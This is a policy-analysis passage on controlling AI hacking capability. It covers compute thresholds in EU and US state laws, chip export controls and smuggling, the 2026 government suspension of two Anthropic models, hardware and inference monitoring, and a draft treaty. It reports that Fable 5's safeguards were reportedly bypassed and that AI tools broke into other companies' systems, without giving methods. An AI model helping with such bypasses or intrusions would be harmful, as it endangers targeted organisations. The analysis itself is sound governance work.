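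The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that developers should consider. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to always assess four risks, including cyber offence. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent to those of larger models, which lets officials act on the model's test results.

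California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which could give officials some warning before a release. No developer needs the state's permission to train or release a model.

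New York and Illinois have copied much of California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act has the same scope as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

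Illinois's SB 315 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the signed act, starts the audits in 2028 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

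President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including safety test results and how they protected the model weights. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The order defined a model as risky if, among other things, it could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

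| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Publish reports and a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Similar to California, plus yearly audits |
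| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training runs, test results and large clusters |

### What counts as a hacking risk

The American state laws mention cyberattacks but leave out most hacking. SB 53 requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For hacking to count, the model must also carry out the cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The New York State Senate used the same wording in its amendments to the RAISE Act.

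The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude probably wouldn't meet this definition, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A thousand separate break-ins at small companies wouldn't meet it either, unless their combined damage counted as one incident and exceeded $1 billion. The definition fits a model attacking a power grid by itself much better than it fits the AI-assisted crime and spying that investigators have described so far.

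The rules on stolen models have a similar gap. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that lost its best hacking model to a foreign spy agency might therefore have no duty to report the theft, even though other companies would urgently need to prepare for attacks. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, which may make theft less likely.

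### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model to just below a threshold and then makes it much better at hacking through post-training. The three state laws count post-training towards the total, and so do the European Commission's guidelines. Whether the company crosses the threshold depends on how much compute it adds:

| First training run (FLOP) | Post-training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above the US state thresholds? |
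|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A company can therefore add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hacking practice to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below every American threshold. The added compute is about 70% of the estimated total for GLM-5's training run, so it could allow a great deal of practice. The thresholds count compute the same way regardless of what the model is trained to do.

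Whether GLM-5.3 reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on its training compute, which Z.ai hasn't disclosed. If its base model took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as GLM-5's seems to have, another 3 × 10²⁴ of post-training would bring it to that threshold. To reach the American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶, Z.ai would have needed 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training, 13 times the compute used for the base. The state laws therefore almost certainly don't cover GLM-5.3, though they may well cover Claude Opus 4.8, which is worse at building exploits.

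The rules are harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. The EU guidelines normally treat the modifying company as a new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like GLM-5, that third is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 53 covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, which suggests that someone who downloads a very large model and slightly improves its hacking ability has no duties under the law. The Illinois bill omits that phrase, so its effect on such a person is less clear.

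The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost over $5 million in compute. At the price estimated for GPT-4's training, $5 million buys about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause could have covered models at a hundredth of the general compute threshold. The amended definition, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, has no such clause. Enforcing the original clause would have required officials to prove distillation, which outsiders can't do for GLM-5.3.

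California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. For now, developers below the threshold may report incidents but don't have to. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, considering whether developers can predict that a model will qualify and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

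The totals also leave out the computing used when a model runs. Compute thresholds are a poor way to decide which models can hack, but they still work reasonably well for finding the few companies at the frontier, and the duties they trigger cost those companies little compared with training.

### Which chips China can buy

Chip controls could reach a developer like Z.ai even if no American or European law on AI models did. The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China. Since October 2023, it has mainly measured a chip's speed like this:

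total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Any chip that scores at least 4,800 needs a licence, as do some slower chips that fit a lot of processing into a small area. The United States also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines there. These measures are meant to stop Chinese companies from making the chips they can't import.

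Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, which scores about 2,400. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, but relented that summer. Officials can impose such a requirement on one company immediately with an "is-informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The same kind of letter later stopped access to Mythos 5.

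Allowing sales of the H200 was a bigger concession. The chip has more memory than the H100 and is equally fast, and it scores more than three times the licence limit. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales revenue. The following month, the Commerce Department began to consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming it would refuse them.

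This case-by-case review applies to chips that score below 21,000 and can move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast. The seller must show that the exports won't leave American customers short, and China can receive no more than half the volume sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must have security procedures to prevent unauthorised use. Deliveries also depend on the Chinese government, which held up imports in January 2026 while encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

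By the earlier estimates, about 32,000 H200s could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 90 days, and about 2,200 could repeat GLM-5's in the same time. The decision therefore affects how many Chinese companies can train large models more than it affects attackers, who need only a server or two. A licence condition that stops Nvidia from supplying a Chinese army unit directly can't stop that unit from downloading a model that a licensed customer has published.

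### Smuggling and enforcement

Smugglers have supplied chips that Chinese companies couldn't legally import. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled sales aren't publicly reported. If each chip were as fast as an H100, 140,000 would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 60 the size of GLM-5's. Even 10,000 would be enough for four runs the size of GLM-5's.

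American prosecutors catch some of these networks. In December 2025, the Justice Department described one that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as GLM-5 seems to have needed.

The Commerce Department's record on export controls is mixed. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the department's export-control bureau wanted to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The bureau hadn't added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A Republican congressman asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. More inspectors could find more smuggled chips, but a small amount of smuggling matters much more for one training run of a few thousand chips than for the race to build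 the biggest model.

### Have the chip controls worked?

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power, and some have had to turn customers away. In January 2026, Z.ai limited daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it couldn't keep up with demand. The same month, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%.

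On this reading, chip controls are one reason open models still trail the best closed ones by several months. A company that uses most of its chips to serve existing customers has fewer left for experiments and large training runs, and American developers can keep building models it can't match. Mythos 5's lead over GLM-5.3 on the hardest exploit tests fits this account. But American developers also complain that they don't have enough chips, so export controls aren't the only cause of the shortage.

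GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are the main evidence against the controls. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its blacklist in January 2025, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology. About 17 months later, the company released GLM-5.2, which hacked about as well as American models released four months earlier. Soon afterwards, GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If the estimates of its training compute are right, Z.ai needed so few chips that only near-perfect controls could have stopped it.

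Both readings can be true, because they concern different amounts of computing. The controls probably make it difficult for Chinese companies to train at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and serve hundreds of millions of people, but they don't prevent a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Z.ai's rationing of its service also matters less for hacking than it seems, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it on chips that Z.ai doesn't supply. A company that can't serve every customer may have more reason to publish its model's weights and let others run the model.

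Critics also argue that controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in 2025 and said they had given Chinese rivals such as Huawei more reason to compete. In January 2026, Z.ai announced an image-generating model it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. If Chinese companies no longer need American chips, the United States will lose a way to slow them down and much of its knowledge of who is buying computing power.

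The argument is plausible, but it is hard to know how much the controls have sped up China's move toward self-reliance in chips. Its government had made that a goal years before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H200 after the United States agreed to sell them. The restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment also make it harder for Huawei and others to replace what they can't import. For limiting hacking, the effect over a year or two matters most, and on that timescale the controls have probably delayed China's most expensive models but done little to slow models like GLM-5.3.

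### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing or smuggling any. It can rent them in a data centre abroad, send its training data there and bring back the finished model. The chips' owner may have bought them legally and kept them in the country where they were supposed to go.

The Wall Street Journal described such an arrangement in November 2025. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a Shanghai AI company was due to use them from China. Each chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the site could repeat GLM-5's training in about five weeks. The site was about the right size to train a hacking model, though nothing suggests that the Shanghai company was building one, and the company said it wasn't doing military research.

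The legal gap exists because export law mainly covers sending things to people. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that letting a foreign customer use software remotely isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

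In May 2025, however, the department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a Chinese customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning could cover a spy agency's hacking model. But a provider usually can't tell what the customer intends, and a general programming model can learn to hack even if nobody lists hacking as its purpose.

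The Biden administration tried another approach in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to many countries, limiting how many chips Chinese companies could rent there. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying the rule "stifled American innovation", as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

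Congress has considered closing the gap more directly through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology, including chips in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but Mayer Brown described it as still pending on 30 June. The bill wouldn't restrict any rentals by itself, because the department would still have to decide which customers and how many chips to cover.

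A rule for large rentals of computing power would make it harder for Chinese companies to train AI models abroad, and most other customers would be unaffected. It would miss an attacker who rents a single server, as would identity checks on large cloud customers.

### The letter that switched off Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. It was meant for the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. By midnight, nobody outside the company could use either model.

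The letter imposed a Commerce Department licence requirement, though people often describe it as a White House ban on Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, wherever that person lived, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't forbid Americans from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell them apart from other users at short notice, so it disabled the models for all customers.

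Officials feared that attackers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that a company, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government how. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It's unclear from the public evidence who was right, since the government never published its assessment. The export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation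 of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

### Was the letter legal?

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain it.

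Neither fits well. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The more basic problem is that the Commerce Department had for years treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. People who use Fable 5 send it text and receive text, but they don't obtain the weights. If such use isn't an export, the department may have had no authority over most of the access it stopped.

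The government could answer that a user can learn a lot about a model from its replies, and that a rival could use them to train its own model, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this would work, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds it more promising to argue that some replies, such as attack instructions, might themselves be controlled technology. But that argument would more easily justify restricting those replies than blocking every foreigner from using the model.

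One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Four House members from both parties had already written to the department to ask what evidence and criteria it used, whether open-weight models had the same capability, and whether officials had skipped a required consultation with other agencies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary.

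The restrictions ended before a court could answer these questions. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release procedures and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners during this period, but in response to a request rather than an export order.

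### Controlling chips or controlling the model

The letter worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models and was willing to obey. Officials could also target particular models and later restore access for organisations they trusted. Chip controls can't do this, because the same chips can run a hacking model or a medical one.

A letter as fast and precise as this one would not have helped against GLM-5.3. The US government can't order Z.ai to shut down copies on other people's servers, and US export rules exempt software that has already spread widely. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The argument is right about weights that anyone can download, but the June shutdown is a counterexample for models that stay on one company's servers.

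Chip controls can affect developers who are less likely to obey legal orders, but they work slowly and only if those developers need many chips. A government can use a legal order to restrict a closed model at home and chip controls to delay a large training run abroad, but neither gives it much control over a modest open-weight model from another country.

The June letter also had drawbacks that chip controls mostly avoid. It interrupted customers who were using the models to find and repair flaws, and it stopped some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the problem that worried officials. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set clear standards if the government wants to switch models on and off. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through an open process based on technical evidence.

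The nearest thing to such a process is President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed ten days before the letter. The order doesn't mention training compute. Officials instead use classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

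This trigger suits hacking better than an operation count does. It could cover a small model that learned to build exploits through post-training and exclude a huge one that hadn't. Its weakness is that developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, point out that companies that don't take part may still lose government contracts or early access to other developers' models.

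American companies have had another reason to cooperate since June. Kessler told Congress that they now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This makes the scheme less voluntary for Anthropic or OpenAI than it appears in the order, but a Chinese developer that publishes its weights has little reason to take part.

The administration finished designing the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed hacking test could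 help attackers or let developers train for it. But without a public standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat two equally capable models alike, which was one of the main complaints about the June letter.

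## What would stricter control of computing require?

Governments would have to track a few thousand AI chips to stop a company from training another GLM-5.3, but only eight to stop someone from attacking with the existing model. Some tools for this are ready or nearly ready, including chip registers, inspections and cheap location checks. Chips that stop working without a valid licence are probably more than five years away. The strictest proposal discussed here, a treaty banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, would leave published models of that size in use. The United States and China have announced nothing close to it.

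### Registers of chips and clusters

The mildest proposal is an official register of AI chips and their owners. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and owners would report when they sell, move or scrap it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 possible controls on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It classes a register as a near-term measure that needs engineering work but no new science.

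Governments could list large rented clusters sooner, because cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours. These records don't cover companies that run their own chips, and no cloud company can see what its customers rent elsewhere.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a register of chips. Governments would report the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials had certified their destruction.

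Neither paper estimates what a register would cost. Most of the cost would probably be paperwork, and the amount would depend on the cutoff. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A register that included single eight-chip servers would cover far more universities and small companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such a list.

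### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A register doesn't help much if smugglers have moved the chips since the last entry. A location check would let a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

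A chip that replies to a server within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this check as near-term. It cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could support the check. A version that could withstand determined physical tampering still needs research.

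The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on whether chips have been diverted. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

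Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits would satisfy this text, and that owners could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice to give sites less time to prepare. The law could lead to automatic location checks or to little more than a scheduled inventory count, depending on what the department chooses.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence that could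 show which country a customer's chips are in. Foster's account is plausible given that tool and the low cost estimate.

The act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

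On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)), and the final text of the defence bill could appear within days. The package would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it.

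The Chip Security Act would make it harder to smuggle the few thousand chips that a model like GLM-5.3 needs. But the March text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad, so it seems to leave out those already in place. The act also wouldn't affect the Shanghai company that planned to rent chips in Indonesia, because those chips would correctly report their location.

### Limits built into the chip

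A stricter proposal is to make chips count their own operations and stop at a limit. In one design, the manufacturer spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit disables the part of the chip it controls until the owner gets a new licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

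Another design puts a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to monitor everything that goes in and out. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. But Nvidia designed these for debugging, and they offer the weakest protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

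Under one scheme, an expired licence would cut the chip's performance to 1% instead of switching it off completely. Intel already uses a similar business model, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

None of the designs for governing AI chips exists as a working product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with built-in limits, and that these chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the limits would be common some time between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, governments may have less influence over chip production, because China and others are building their own chip industries.

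The protection wouldn't have to be perfect. The paper suggests making it more expensive for companies and criminals to break the limits than to obey them, and making sure that tampering by a state leaves evidence. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, but it could do more damage by interfering with the chips' design or the factory that makes them.

The strongest political objection is that whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Chip-producing countries would gain this power, so countries that import the chips would have good reason to refuse. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

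A limit on operations is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. The 100-million-token attack run described earlier takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single H100 working at 10% of its rated speed completes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 30 days, enough for 32 such runs. A monthly limit that lets a hospital use one chip normally would therefore let an attacker make that many attempts.

### Checking what the chips are doing

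Governments may want to know what a computer is working on without seeing the model or its training data. In a cooperative data centre, software can make a good guess from signals such as power use and network traffic. One set of programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when the owner tries to hide the training.

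A more reliable method is to check a sample of the training itself. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used next. An inspector picks one saved copy, repeats the training from there and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. But the method is still immature, and rival countries would need to repeat the work on a neutral cluster that both trusted.

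The protected area on an H100 may eventually make some of this unnecessary by producing a signed record of what the chip ran. As of April 2026, Nvidia's version didn't yet support work spread across several chips, so it couldn't be used to verify any large training run. In-person inspection is ready now, but it takes a lot of staff and can't cover every site all the time.

The table compares these measures for a large training run and for an attack from one server. The readiness ratings and the cost and time estimates come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

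| Measure | Readiness | Known cost or time | Large training run | Attack from one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term | No estimate | Shows who has enough chips | Shows the owner at most |
| Software location check | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years | Exposes smuggled chips | Shows where the server is at most |
| Operation limit on the chip | Needs research | 5.5 to 8 years until widespread | Could stop it | Too few operations to stand out |
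| Repeating samples of training | Needs research | No estimate | Could confirm what the developer declared | Doesn't apply |
| On-site inspection | Ready | Many inspectors | Works at known sites | Impractical for so many small sites |

These measures reveal very little about attacks because researchers designed most of them to monitor training, and attacking a network with a finished model involves no training.

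### Governing how people use models

The alternative is to govern inference, the running of finished models. *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to do this, including checking customers, verifying which model a company is running, and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fifteen of the 20 use technology that at least one major provider already has in production. A second reviewer rated seven of the methods, agreeing with the paper on five and differing by one step on the other two.

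For hacking, these controls matter more than limits on training. Training limits come too late for published models, and they can't distinguish a future hacking tool from a good programming assistant. During an attack, a company that reads the model's requests and commands can see what it is doing and stop that customer without affecting the rest. Limiting how many tokens a suspicious customer can use also reduces the threat, because a larger token budget lets a model complete harder attacks.

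Existing compute thresholds don't cover any of this. Cloud companies could extend them by counting each customer's chip-hours and raising an alert near a set limit, without looking at the customer's data. This works for training, where a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours at 40% of the rated speed. But the attack run described earlier takes only 22 H100-hours, so a customer could make more than 300 such runs before reaching a limit set at 7,000. To spot an attack, the company has to look at what the customer is doing as well as how much computing it uses.

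Privacy is the strongest objection to monitoring how people use models, because checking every question they ask reveals much more about individuals than checking a company's one large training run. *Beyond Training* notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Customer checks are also harder to apply to model use than to training, because providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

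Like account bans, the controls work only if someone other than the attacker runs the model. Further training can remove safeguards built into an open model, though a hosting platform's own controls can survive. According to the paper, none of the 20 methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Inference controls would therefore be most useful for closed models and for companies that host open ones. The paper cites a warning that restricting access to open models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Controlling hardware strictly enough to catch a single private server would be far more intrusive than any current law.

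### A treaty against large training runs

MIRI, a US non-profit, has drafted a treaty that goes much further than any of these measures. MIRI thinks that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. It wants a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades. Hacking is only a secondary concern, but the draft shows in detail what strict control of computing could involve.

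The draft sets three limits on training. The table uses the earlier assumptions of H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed.

| Training compute | Rule | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report the run and get approval | 3 | 4.5 kW |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that predate the treaty | 32 | 45 kW |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all | 320 | 450 kW |

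The treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present. A run of 10²² FLOP needs only three chips and costs about $50,000 at the price estimated for GPT-4's training. Even a run at the 10²⁴ limit draws less than a twentieth of the power a site must use for satellites to identify it reliably. Watching large sites would miss nearly everything the treaty regulates, so governments would have to count chips.

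MIRI would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. It calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming lower-precision numbers and 50% utilisation. At that rate they would pass the 10²³ limit in about ten weeks, so a small group could break the rules on existing models with hardware it was allowed to own. MIRI acknowledges that the cutoff may have to drop, for example to eight H100s, but eight can hold a compressed version of GLM-5.2.

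The limits would make it illegal to train another model like GLM-5.3 from scratch. GLM-5 alone took an estimated 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the maximum. It would also be illegal to use more than 10²³ FLOP, about 1.4% of GLM-5's training compute, to improve an existing base model. GLM-5.3's post-training could easily have exceeded that.

The treaty would not remove GLM-5.3, and MIRI accepts that governments can't stop people from using models that are already published. It wants to act before dangerous models exist. Otherwise, it says, governments would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. Models that are dangerous for hacking already exist, so limiting AI hacking would require controlling inference too.

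Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Matching Mythos Preview with 10²⁴ FLOP would require a 500-fold reduction from Greenblatt's guess of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take 5.7 years if the computing needed fell threefold each year, 3.5 years if it fell sixfold, and about 18 months if it fell sixtyfold. Using extra computing when a model runs would weaken the limits further. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds like MIRI's remain useful but need to account for this.

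MIRI proposes banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and some kinds of distributed training. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. But a few people with ordinary computers might discover a better method, and MIRI admits that such small efforts would be hard to find.

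### How governments would enforce it

The draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring. They could use sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, intelligence services and tips from whistleblowers. Owners might have to move small clusters into larger buildings, but could still use them remotely. MIRI is unsure whether governments could find sites with 1,000 chips, and thinks finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

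Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Factories that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared sites, inspectors could check what the chips were doing with cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated samples of declared work. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to turn the chips off. MIRI expects that inspectors would need to be on site at first, because it considers today's remote checks too easy to bypass.

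For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on both countries' intelligence services, and on asylum for whistleblowers, to make cheating risky anyway.

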